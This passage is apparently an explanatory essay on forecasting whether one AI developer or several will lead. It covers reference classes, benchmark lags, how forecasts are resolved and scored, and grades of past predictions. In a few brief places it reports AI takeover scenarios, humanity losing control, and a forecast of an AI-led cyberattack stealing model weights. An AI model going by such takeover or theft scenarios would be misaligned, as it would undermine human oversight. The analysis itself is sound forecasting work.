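The estimate also depends on when the record starts. The only long spell was the first, when OpenAI had few serious competitors. If the record began with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, it would contain 17 spells, none of them long. Laplace's rule would then give a 5 per cent chance that any given spell is long, and a 35 per cent chance of at least one long spell in eight. Epoch AI doesn't publish index scores for models from before 2023, but it thinks they are unlikely to have led for long.

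### The dispute over the outside view

The ECI data don't show which unit to use. Advocates of the outside view accept such difficulties because they think people forecast worse without the outside view. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, so they base their forecasts on plans and scenarios and are too optimistic. In McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, Lovallo says people usually make decisions using the inside view, which in business often starts with a spreadsheet.

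Kahneman wanted forecasters to start with a base rate and adjust it for the details of the case. In McKinsey Quarterly, he compared this method, the outside view, to guessing a woman's height. The best first guess is the average for women in her city, and learning that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team justifies raising it. An outside-view forecast about one of Kahneman's own projects was very accurate, but he didn't treat it as evidence for the method because a single success could be luck.

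Kahneman and Lovallo described people's optimism about their own plans. A company that expects to keep its lead for two years is making that kind of forecast, so outsiders have good reason to discount it. There is less reason to discount an outsider's prediction that the company will pull ahead, because the outsider isn't forecasting their own plan.

Yudkowsky accepted the experiments but objected to using them to end an argument. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which was also when they said they had finished similar work in the past. He thought it reasonable to ignore a student's reasons why this time would be different, because the new essay was the same kind of task as the earlier ones. He saw no comparable set of past cases for self-improving AI.

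Yudkowsky used the term "reference class tennis" for arguments over which past events to compare AI with. Hanson compared advanced AI to the arrival of farming and industry and expected much faster growth across the whole economy. The blogger taw compared belief in an intelligence explosion to prophecies of a new world, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky could have answered with the origin of life. Each comparison supports a different forecast, and whatever happens, someone can say afterwards that the right one was obvious.

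Hanson replied that he had spent years engaging with Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to end the discussion. He argued that inside and outside views differ by degree. Outside views, he said, rely on surface features that have proved useful elsewhere, while inside views rely on longer chains of inference, which deserve more suspicion. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually try to end the discussion, though he thought Hanson had done so in one post. Yudkowsky suggested listing the underlying events without labels such as "growth mode" and asking how much they reveal about AI.

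The ECI spells pass that test better than most historical evidence because they involve the same companies and the same kind of product as the forecast. For a forecast covering the next few months, they are close to being samples from the same population. They are much weaker evidence about a period in which AI systems do most AI research.

Kokotajlo wanted people to stop using the term "outside view". His *Taboo “Outside View”* lists eight things he had heard people call the outside view, including trend extrapolation, deference to experts and distrust of anything that sounds like science fiction. One model of AI timelines appears on both this list and his list for the inside view. He guessed that only a fifth of uses involved reference classes, yet the other methods benefited from the good reputation of reference classes. He also rejected the common practice of combining several inside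 and outside views with weights chosen by intuition, which he said research on forecasting tournaments doesn't recommend.

A reviewer of Kokotajlo's post replied that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "capitalism", and that asking what someone means is enough. Kokotajlo found this milder proposal sensible but preferred his own, because he doubted that people share an understanding of the term. Another reader kept using the two terms for reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms.

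His complaint applies to a statement such as "on the outside view, no AI company will pull ahead". The speaker might mean the 18 ECI spells, the trend in lags, or a comparison with chipmaking. The spells are a small reference class, the trend could break, and chipmaking is a single industry, so each deserves a different amount of trust.

A forecaster who always names the reference class still has to choose one. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and only 10 paid for. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only person there who is both a former Boy Scout and a Canadian. The chance that he didn't pay is 99 per cent if he is classed as a spectator, 10 per cent if classed as a Boy Scout and 33 per cent if classed as a Canadian.

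Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of this problem affect other informative theories of probability as well as those that define probability as frequency, which some philosophers had thought were the only ones affected. He proposed that every probability is conditional on something, so Alfred can have one probability as a Canadian and another as a Boy Scout without contradiction. Hájek conceded that this doesn't tell the ticket inspector which probability to act on.

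Roth and Tolbert show that the problem gets easier when people make many predictions. If two hospital models disagree about which patients will return within 12 weeks, the patients they disagree about form a separate reference class. At least one model must be wrong about that group, and its makers can correct it once the outcomes are known, but a single prediction about Alfred can't be checked this way.

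Whether AI ends up unipolar is also a single case, but forecasters can break the question into many smaller predictions, such as whether each of ten developers will be within six months of the frontier at the end of each quarter. That gives 40 predictions a year. If one forecaster is consistently more optimistic about Chinese developers than another, the results for those developers will soon show who is closer. The predictions aren't independent, though, so 40 of them contain much less information than 40 separate cases.

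In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser suggests using several reference classes. He compares forecasting to choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. A visitor can combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and a general liking for Asian food, giving more weight to whichever usually predicts best. The visitor should then adjust for special circumstances, such as having just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour. He also suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others.

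A commenter on Muehlhauser's post warns that the standard Bayesian method for averaging models assumes that exactly one of them is right. In tests by Monteith and colleagues (2011), it did worse than a version that allowed the truth to be a mixture of models. In AI, too, developers can copy each other quickly while rising costs force some of them out, so a forecaster doesn't have to choose between a model based on copying and one based on costs.

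### Fast imitation and shakeouts

Arguments that seem to conflict are sometimes about different things. A commenter on *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* observed that models tend to be local, meaning that each supports strong claims about a few matters and none about most others. The record of fast imitation is evidence about how far followers lag behind, while the record of industry shakeouts is evidence about how many followers remain, so the two conflict only when a forecast depends on both.

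A forecast that at least three companies will be within six months of the frontier depends on both how many companies are competing and how quickly they copy the leader. Suppose, for illustration, that each company other than the leader has an independent 70 per cent chance of being that close. With five companies, the forecast has a 92 per cent chance of coming true. If only three remain, both followers have to be close, and the chance falls to 49 per cent, even though imitation is as fast as before. If faster copying raised each follower's chance to 90 per cent, the forecast's chance would rise only to 81 per cent.

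Forecasters should therefore give more weight to the record of industry shakeouts if they see evidence that well-funded developers are giving up on frontier training. Signs of this would include a company permanently renting out most of its chips, merging its research team into a rival's, or continuing to sell older models without starting a new one. A long slowdown in revenue would also justify giving that record more weight, because many developers depend on investors who expect growth. A fall in the number of companies releasing any model would be weaker evidence, since most of them were never close to the frontier.

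Imitation deserves more weight when new companies get within the six-month limit and existing followers stay within it on a shrinking share of the leader's budget. One good model isn't enough evidence, because a company can spend heavily to catch up once and then fail to pay for the next generation. The historical shakeouts took years, so survival through 2027 would be weak evidence that five developers can last until 2035.

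### Stable lags and a change of regime

Lags of a few months have been normal since early 2024, and a forecaster who extrapolates will expect the same in 2028. The argument about research feedback implies that the conditions behind those lags could change, and data from before such a change can't show how likely it is.

The speed of computer chips is a useful precedent. The speed of a single processor rose steadily for decades, then stopped rising in about 2004. Muehlhauser presented this as a success for the inside view, because engineers who understood heat and power consumption could see that the trend would end. One reader asked whether anyone had predicted this in advance.

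A researcher working for Muehlhauser later reported in the comments that the industry's own technical plans had described the main physical problems well in advance and correctly placed the danger between 2003 and 2005. But he found nobody who had predicted that the trend would definitely end then, and the plans published from 2001 to 2005 still included clock-speed targets that turned out to be much too high. Engineers knew from the mechanism that the trend was at risk, but they didn't understand it well enough to stop planning for the trend to continue.

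A stable lag between the leading developer and the others is only weak evidence that the leader hasn't begun to speed up alone, because a private speed-up can take a year or more to show in published scores. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that such a speed-up has begun at 30 per cent, and the chance that the lag stays stable for the next six months at 80 per cent with a speed-up and 95 per cent without one. Six stable months would lower the 30 per cent only to 27. A clear increase in the lag would be four times as likely with a speed-up as without one (20 per cent against 5) and would raise the 30 per cent to 63.

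The followers' pace of improvement could show, months before the lag changes, whether the leader is speeding up alone. If it is, the score gap widens while the followers improve at their old pace. The gap also widens if everyone speeds up and the lag stays the same, but then the followers improve faster than before.

A change of regime becomes more likely if independent evaluators find that the leader's research is speeding up more than its rivals', or that the gap between its unreleased and public models has grown. Lags are more likely to stay stable if several companies speed up by similar amounts. Another year or two of stable lags while AI does a growing share of the research would also make continued stability more likely, because a private speed-up would be hard to hide for that long.

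### Many followers and few leaders

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google led Epoch AI's ECI between GPT-4's release and June 2026, but at the end of April 2026, Meta, Moonshot and Z.ai were also within six months of the frontier. Followers can get this close without taking the lead because copying helps a developer approach the frontier much more than it helps it overtake the leader. A forecast of how many developers will be comparably capable therefore has to include the followers, while a forecast of who will build the best model in 2028 is mostly about the leaders.

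The estimated chance that a newcomer will take the lead depends on another choice of reference class. All 18 leading models came from three companies, so Laplace's rule gives a 5 per cent chance that a fourth company will make the next one. But those three companies could be identified only in hindsight. A forecaster in 2023 would have asked whether the next leading model would come from a company that hadn't led before. That happened twice among the 17 models after GPT-4, with Anthropic and with Google, so the rule gives a 16 per cent chance that it will happen with the next one.

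Having many followers gives less protection against a unipolar outcome if they all depend on the leader. If four followers each have an independent 70 per cent chance of being within six months of the leader, the chance that none of them is that close is less than 1 per cent. If all four learn mainly from the leader's outputs, they could fall behind together when the leader restricts access, and that chance could be as high as 30 per cent.

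The best evidence about how much followers depend on leaders would come from a period in which the leaders held back their strongest models. If followers kept improving at their usual pace, a forecaster should count them as independent developers, but if their progress slowed within a few months, the forecaster should give more weight to the small number of leaders. Developing an important capability before anyone else would also show that a follower could do more than copy, and would be much stronger evidence than a high score on a public test.

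### A published forecast of unipolar and multipolar outcomes

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forecast posted online, uses conditioning to estimate how the arrival of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, will change the balance of power between countries. In its unipolar outcome, a single nation gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the future. In its multipolar outcome, no nation has such an advantage through at least the end of this century. The third outcome is an existential catastrophe, in which humanity is destroyed or loses control. The forecast gives a 50 per cent chance that the world will have settled into one of the three by the end of 2031.

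The probabilities come from two questions: which outcome the leading project will aim for, and whether the attempt will avoid catastrophe.

| Outcome attempted | Chance of the attempt | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolar | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6, or about 17% |
| Multipolar | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4, or 25% |

The other 58 per cent is the probability of catastrophe. In the forecast, unipolar attempts are more dangerous because a country racing in secret would take fewer safety precautions. Among the futures that avoid catastrophe, 60 per cent are multipolar and 40 per cent are unipolar.

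The ranking depends on a few guesses, for which the forecast cites no reference class. If half of unipolar attempts, instead of a quarter, avoided catastrophe, the unipolar probability would rise to 33 per cent and exceed the multipolar probability of 25 per cent. The calculation also assumes that an attempt at one outcome never ends in the other. But in one of the forecast's stories, a country secretly seeks dominance, gets caught, and has to join a multinational project. If one in ten unipolar attempts ended this way instead of in catastrophe, the multipolar probability would rise to about 32 per cent.

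A commenter objected that the forecast seemed to assume AI would give a country a decisive advantage before becoming a danger to everyone. The forecaster replied that an AI takeover was the most likely outcome. A country could gain the advantage if it had a large secret lead and also knew how to control superintelligence, but the forecaster thought it unlikely that a country would have both.

The percentages don't translate directly into a forecast about companies. Five American developers could stay within weeks of one another while the United States gained a decisive advantage over every other country, an outcome that would be unipolar under the forecast's definition. A company could also be a year ahead of all its rivals without giving its country such an advantage.

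## What forecasters have predicted and how the predictions are scored

Nobody will know for years whether the probabilities in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* were accurate. Other forecasts about AI developers have reached their deadlines or soon will, but most are hard to score because the forecasters gave no probability or didn't say what would count as success.

### Writing a question that can be resolved

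Nobody could resolve the question "Will one lab pull decisively ahead before AGI arrives?" People disagree about what artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, so the question has no closing date. One reader might call a three-month lead decisive, while another might require the company to be so powerful that no government could resist it. It is also unclear whether unreleased models count.

A better question is how many companies will be within 182 days of the public frontier on 31 December 2028. The possible answers are one, two or three, four to six, and seven or more. The resolution criteria could be:

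- Scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as Epoch AI publishes it on 31 January 2029, which leaves a month to test models released in December.
- A company's lag is the number of days since any public model first matched or beat the company's best score. The leader has a lag of zero and counts as one company.
- Companies with the same majority owner count as one. A company doesn't count if it built its best model from another company's weights.
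- A model is public from the day that any business can buy access to it or download it. Models that only approved organisations can use don't count.
- If Epoch AI has stopped publishing the index, the question is void.

Google invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, but under the ownership rule the two would count separately unless Google bought a majority stake in Anthropic. Someone worried about a supplier cutting off a rival might want a stricter rule.

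Counting only public models keeps the question answerable but misses leads held by unreleased models. To include those, a question writer could count an unreleased model from the day an independent tester publishes results for it. That would still have left out Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had no ECI score in spring 2026.

Trying the rules on a past date can reveal problems. On 16 June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within 182 days of the frontier and Meta was 187 days behind, so the answer would have been "two or three". If a small revision to the scores had brought Meta five days closer, the answer would have been "four to six". No wording can completely prevent small revisions from changing the answer, so a single result near a boundary is weak evidence about who forecasts well.

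### Questions on forecasting sites

Good Judgment Open, a website where volunteers submit probabilities, sets precise criteria for its question *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026). The answer depends on the Center for AI Safety's online ranking, at about 5 p.m. Eastern time that day, of models on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult academic questions. If two organisations tie, the one that reached the score first wins. Google led the ranking on 2 February with 38.3 per cent.

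The answer will be clear but will show little about whether capabilities are distributed, because a company that wins by a tenth of a point counts the same as one that wins by 20 points.

Manifold, a site where people bet play money, hosts the question *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA be at most 7%?* GPQA is a set of science questions. A gap of exactly 7 per cent counts as yes and 7.1 per cent as no. One trader pointed out that if the best models all approached the maximum score, the answer would almost always be yes. The question's creator asked traders whether they would accept a switch to GPQA Diamond, a harder selection of the same questions. Traders reported a gap of 4.2 per cent on that version at one time and 11.1 per cent at another, so the answer depends heavily on the date.

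A gap given as a percentage also needs a stated method of calculation. If the leader scores 90 and the follower 83.5, the gap is 6.5 percentage points, but the follower's score is 7.2 per cent lower. A question about whether the gap is within 7 per cent would resolve yes on the first measure and no on the second.

Forecasts based on an index are also harder to score when the index changes. Manifold's question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* resolves using Epoch AI's latest official scores at the end of the year, even if Epoch has changed its methods. If the scores no longer mean the same thing, the person resolving the question may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous, so traders have to guess what that person will consider comparable.

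A market on the top score doesn't show how far the leader will be ahead of its closest rival. Adding a market on the rival's score wouldn't either, so forecasting the gap requires a question about the gap itself. Suppose traders think the leader is equally likely to score 170 or 180, and the rival is equally likely to score 165 or 175. If the same advances raise both scores, the gap will be 5 points in either case. If the scores are independent, the leader could be 15 points ahead or the rival could be 5 points ahead.

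### Scoring a probability

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that at least three companies will be within six months of the frontier. The score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if that happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

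The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes 70 per cent and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If the same person says 90 per cent to sound more confident, the expected score worsens to 0.25.

When the possible answers have an order, such as a number of developers, forecasters can use the *ranked probability score*. It compares running totals of probability, so it penalizes a near miss less than a distant one. In the example below, the outcome is "4–6".

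| Number of companies | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Running total of the forecast | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Running total of the outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared difference | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 |

The score is 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.21. If a second forecaster swaps the first two probabilities, giving 0.3 to one company and 0.1 to two or three, the score rises to 0.29 because more weight is on the answer furthest below the outcome. A Brier score summed over the four answers would be 0.50 for both forecasters. If the outcome had been "2–3", the original forecast would have scored 0.41, so a difference of a few days in Meta's lag could nearly double a forecaster's score.

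A score also has to be compared with a baseline. If the number of companies near the frontier stays in the same category in nine quarters out of ten, somebody who always gives a 90 per cent chance of no change will average 0.09 on the Brier score without knowing anything about AI. A forecaster has to score below 0.09 to show any insight.

### The open-weight trend line

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026), the founder of the AI company Doubleword, predicted when open-weight models would catch up with the frontier. He measured their lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The lag had been shrinking since about summer 2024, and the straight line he drew through it in June 2026 reached zero around 3 December.

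Dborin didn't fully trust this result. He repeated the calculation on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis, and the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. Open-weight models had narrowed their lag on coding from 15 months to one or two, but had fallen moderately further behind on most other measures. He concluded that the choice of measure could support either forecast.

According to Raschka, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on 3 December. The trend line was therefore wrong by three months and the flat average by a little under two. But Raschka measured the lag on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, because the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions. For the trend line to have been right, the lags on the two indices would have to differ by three months.

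There were reasons to expect the line to flatten. Most of the improvement seems to have come from coding, where open-weight models were only a month or two behind. Copying also takes time, and the lag can reach zero only if an open-weight developer matches the leader's newest model on the day it comes out or overtakes the leader.

Past results also made the December date unlikely. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that no open-weight model had ever been alone in first place on a broad combined index, though some had briefly tied for first or led narrower tests. A forecaster who knew this would have given the date a low probability even without looking at the individual tests.

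The choice of tests could matter even more than the choice of index. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. If the same ratio applied to the December figure, the lag would have been close to six months. Some of the difference may come from testers running open models through outside companies that serve them badly.

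### Whether a Chinese company took the lead

The investor Nathan Benaich publishes about ten predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* and grades them a year later. In October 2025, he predicted that a Chinese company would overtake the mostly American leaders on a major leaderboard, such as Arena or Artificial Analysis. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) gave a shorter version: "A Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard."

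State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* argues that when two models score almost the same, the next one released can easily take the lead. It cites DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME mathematics competition against 79.2 for OpenAI's o1, and 49.2 against 48.9 on a set of software problems. The argument is sound for models of the same generation, but OpenAI had announced o1 months before R1 came out, so R1 narrowly beat an older model.

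In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached first place on WebDev, Arena's leaderboard for building websites. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counted this as a hit, but noted that K3 led on one task, not overall. Benaich (2026) published *The State of AI Report 2026* on 8 October.

State of AI Report had set a higher standard in its earlier explanation, writing that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar" and that the result should cover broad capability, last through routine updates and affect what practitioners think. Kimi K3 arguably met the last condition. NDTV reported that demand nearly exhausted Moonshot's computing capacity in less than two days, and that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers. But a coding leaderboard doesn't measure broad capability, so by that standard the prediction was at best partly right.

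The prediction's original wording is loose enough to allow the more generous grade, since WebDev is one of Arena's leaderboards and Arena was one of its examples. The prediction may have been true before Benaich made it, because Stanford HAI found that American and Chinese models had "traded places at the top of performance rankings multiple times since early 2025". A question that named the leaderboard and required a month in first place would have prevented the dispute.

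The State of AI Report counts 33 of its own 69 graded predictions since 2018 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a hit rate of 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if partial successes count as half. The predictions had no probabilities attached, so these rates are weak evidence of skill. Getting half right would be much more impressive for a set of long shots than for a set of near-certainties.

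Two of State of AI Report's older predictions show how much the closing date matters. In 2021, it predicted that Anthropic would become a third major centre of AGI research within a year. It graded this a miss, but Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took the lead on the ECI in early 2024. In 2020, it predicted that a large company would close its AI laboratory, and it gave itself partial credit when Alibaba's dwindled in a restructuring. By 2026, Alibaba had one of the best Chinese models. A forecaster who treated either result as permanent would have misidentified the leading developers.

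### FutureSearch's ranking of companies

Around the start of 2026, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked five companies on five factors to predict which would have the best AI at the end of the year.

| Company | Model quality | Data | Compute | Talent | Research automation | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
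| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google had the best average, but the author chose Anthropic because he gave more weight to talent and to the use of AI in research. Anthropic ranks above Google only if each of those two factors counts at least 1.75 times as much as each of the others. He expected the company with the best research feedback to win, and he took Anthropic's strong models as evidence that data matters less than people think.

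By early December, FutureSearch's choice of Anthropic looked good. Anthropic led the Progress Index and was ahead of OpenAI and Google on FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering test. But Google was slightly ahead on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, and FutureSearch hadn't specified a measure for judging its forecast or given a probability.

The timing also helped the forecast. Anthropic took the lead on FrontierSWE v2 only in November, so a forecast for the end of October would have failed there. When the lead changes this often, correctly predicting the leader on one day is weak evidence for the theory behind the forecast, that research feedback would be decisive.

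In a later forecast, FutureSearch put the chance that OpenAI would produce a "step change" model before the end of 2026 at roughly 9 per cent. It chose this figure partly because OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, and partly because dominating a wide range of tests is much harder than topping one index. The forecast's Brier score will be 0.008 if OpenAI doesn't produce such a model and 0.83 if it does.

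### The lead assumed in *AI 2027*

In AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, the other companies are three to nine months behind the fictional leader, OpenBrain, in late 2025. By early 2026, several public models, including one with open weights, match the model OpenBrain was selling a few months earlier. In mid-2026, the best Chinese company is about six months behind.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the race was closer than they and their co-authors had assumed, with a lead of "more like" zero to two months among the top American companies. A reader asked how they could grade this without naming the leader, and doubted that any company was in the lead, because each was ahead in different areas.

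When the gaps between developers are measured with the ECI, the scenario's grade depends heavily on the day. On 4 February 2026, the scenario's predicted lag of three to nine months fitted Anthropic, which was about six months behind OpenAI, and narrowly missed Google, at about two and a half months. By 12 February, when Lifland and Kokotajlo published their grades, Anthropic had a new model and was only a week behind, and Google was almost three months behind.

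The scenario was more accurate about the gap with China. On 16 June 2026, the best Chinese model was seven months behind on the ECI, close to the six-month gap in *AI 2027*, though the gap was smaller on the Progress Index that summer. The open-weight prediction was also reasonable, since Epoch AI put the average open-weight lag at four months in early 2026.

These results test the scenario's starting lead, but hardly test its central argument that research feedback will make such a lead enormously valuable. In the scenario, AI was already making OpenBrain's progress on methods 50 per cent faster in early 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo now think the real speed-up was behind that schedule, so the conditions for the argument have not yet been met.

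Lifland and Kokotajlo also estimated overall AI progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's predicted pace in February and about 75 per cent in July. Neither figure measures how accurate the scenario was about the lead, because a scenario can be roughly right about the speed of progress and wrong about how evenly companies share it.

### A prediction that open models would fade

In 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about the race to build AGI. He expected open-weight models to fade as American companies kept their best methods secret, which would give the United States a lasting advantage. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* graded this prediction "Wrong" because models from DeepSeek and Alibaba were only three to six months behind the frontier and cost much less.

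A commenter on *How did Leo do?*, a discussion of the same essays, called this verdict the most contested. It is contested partly because one grade covers two claims. Open-weight models clearly didn't fade, but the American lead hasn't disappeared, since no Chinese model had led the ECI by June 2026.

### What simulation games can show

Some researchers study the question with simulation games. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent. They spend research capacity to move through four levels of technology, the last of which is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine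 did.

More than one team often reached the last level on the final turn, a pattern the researchers call "winners take all rather than winner takes all". Each team then rolled dice to see whether its AI was safe, and the story ended badly if any roll failed. Occasionally, a game ended earlier because one side had gained a decisive advantage through cyberattacks.

The rules partly explain why teams so often succeeded on the same turn. A turn seems to represent two years, because the game holds American elections every two turns and describes that as four years. Two teams that succeed on the same turn could therefore be more than a year apart, too far to count as comparably capable under a six-month limit. A facilitator can also introduce a scientific breakthrough that every team can use, and teams can steal each other's research. If discoveries were easier to keep secret, more games would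 probably end with a single winner.

The evidence is also informal. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say how many games ended with several winners, and facilitators kept written records of only 17 of the 43 games. The three facilitators whose recollections make up the results also co-wrote the paper. Most groups included people who worked on AI or were training to, and all five conference games took place at effective altruism events, so the players may have acted out expectations they already shared.

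Games can show how people respond to a lead. In quite a few sessions, the runner-up and its allies attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Companies usually sided with their own governments, so a race among several companies often turned into a race between two blocs. A forecaster who had thought only about costs and copying might have missed both possibilities. The games don't show how likely either one is in reality, where an attack could kill people.

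The team behind *AI 2027* has run a similar exercise over 30 times with groups of 8 to 14 people. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the exercise begins in April 2027, after an American company has built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. Governments sometimes leave the leading company in control, and a few sessions end in a world war. Because every session starts after the theft, the exercise can't help estimate whether a leader would keep its models secret.

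Games would be more informative as experiments, because a count of endings under one set of rules mostly reflects those rules. If organisers let teams steal research in half the sessions and banned it in the other half, the difference in results would show how much theft affects the outcome among those players.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run claims

People who disagree about the 2030s often suggest trusting whoever has forecast recent events most accurately. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, has collected some evidence on this. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, had 169 participants, including subject experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasting). One aim, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, was to find out whether short-term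 accuracy is linked to long-term forecasts.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Their overall records therefore provide very little basis for choosing between the two groups' views of the distant future.

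Two groups can score equally overall but differently on one subject. The 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. According to a machine-written summary in the Longterm Wiki, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the AI advances that happened, while experts gave 24.6 per cent. A single forecast of 9.7 per cent for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.82, compared with 0.57 for a forecast of 24.6 per cent. Both are worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent.

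More recent forecasts of AI progress follow the same pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September.

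Accurate forecasts of how fast AI will progress don't guarantee accurate forecasts of the gaps between developers. Todd points out that *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Although the scenario underestimated the leading company's revenue, it overestimated that company's lead over American rivals, so its record on revenue would have been a poor guide to its record on the lead.

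There are also too few results to separate good forecasters from lucky ones. Suppose a forecaster's Brier scores on individual questions typically vary by 0.25 around the average. Over 38 independent questions, the average would be uncertain by about 0.04 in either direction (0.25 ÷ √38), so someone averaging 0.15 might be no better than someone averaging 0.19. Few people have answered even ten scorable questions about the gaps between AI developers.

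A larger problem is that people can agree about the near future and disagree about what happens later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to expect higher test scores in 2025. But someone could expect rapid gains on tests and still think human-level AI is far away, because they consider the tests a poor measure of progress towards it. Results on those tests wouldn't show whether that person was right about human-level AI.

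The same applies to concentration. Suppose two forecasters both give a 90 per cent chance that at least three companies will be within six months of the frontier at the end of 2027. For 2035, one gives a 30 per cent chance because she expects strong research feedback, and the other gives 80 per cent. They will get identical scores for 2027, which won't support either view of 2035.

Questions about the nearer future on which the two forecasters disagree would be more useful. The State of AI Report has an open prediction that within a year, a team of AI systems will beat human-led research on AI models, given equal time and computing power. Suppose the forecaster who expects strong feedback gives this a 60 per cent chance and the other gives it 20. If it happens, the odds in favour of her view should triple (60 per cent against 20), and if it doesn't, they should halve (40 per cent against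 80). Even if it happens, we still won't know whether the leader could keep the benefit to itself. Another open prediction in the report, that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a leading company's closed model, is relevant to that question.
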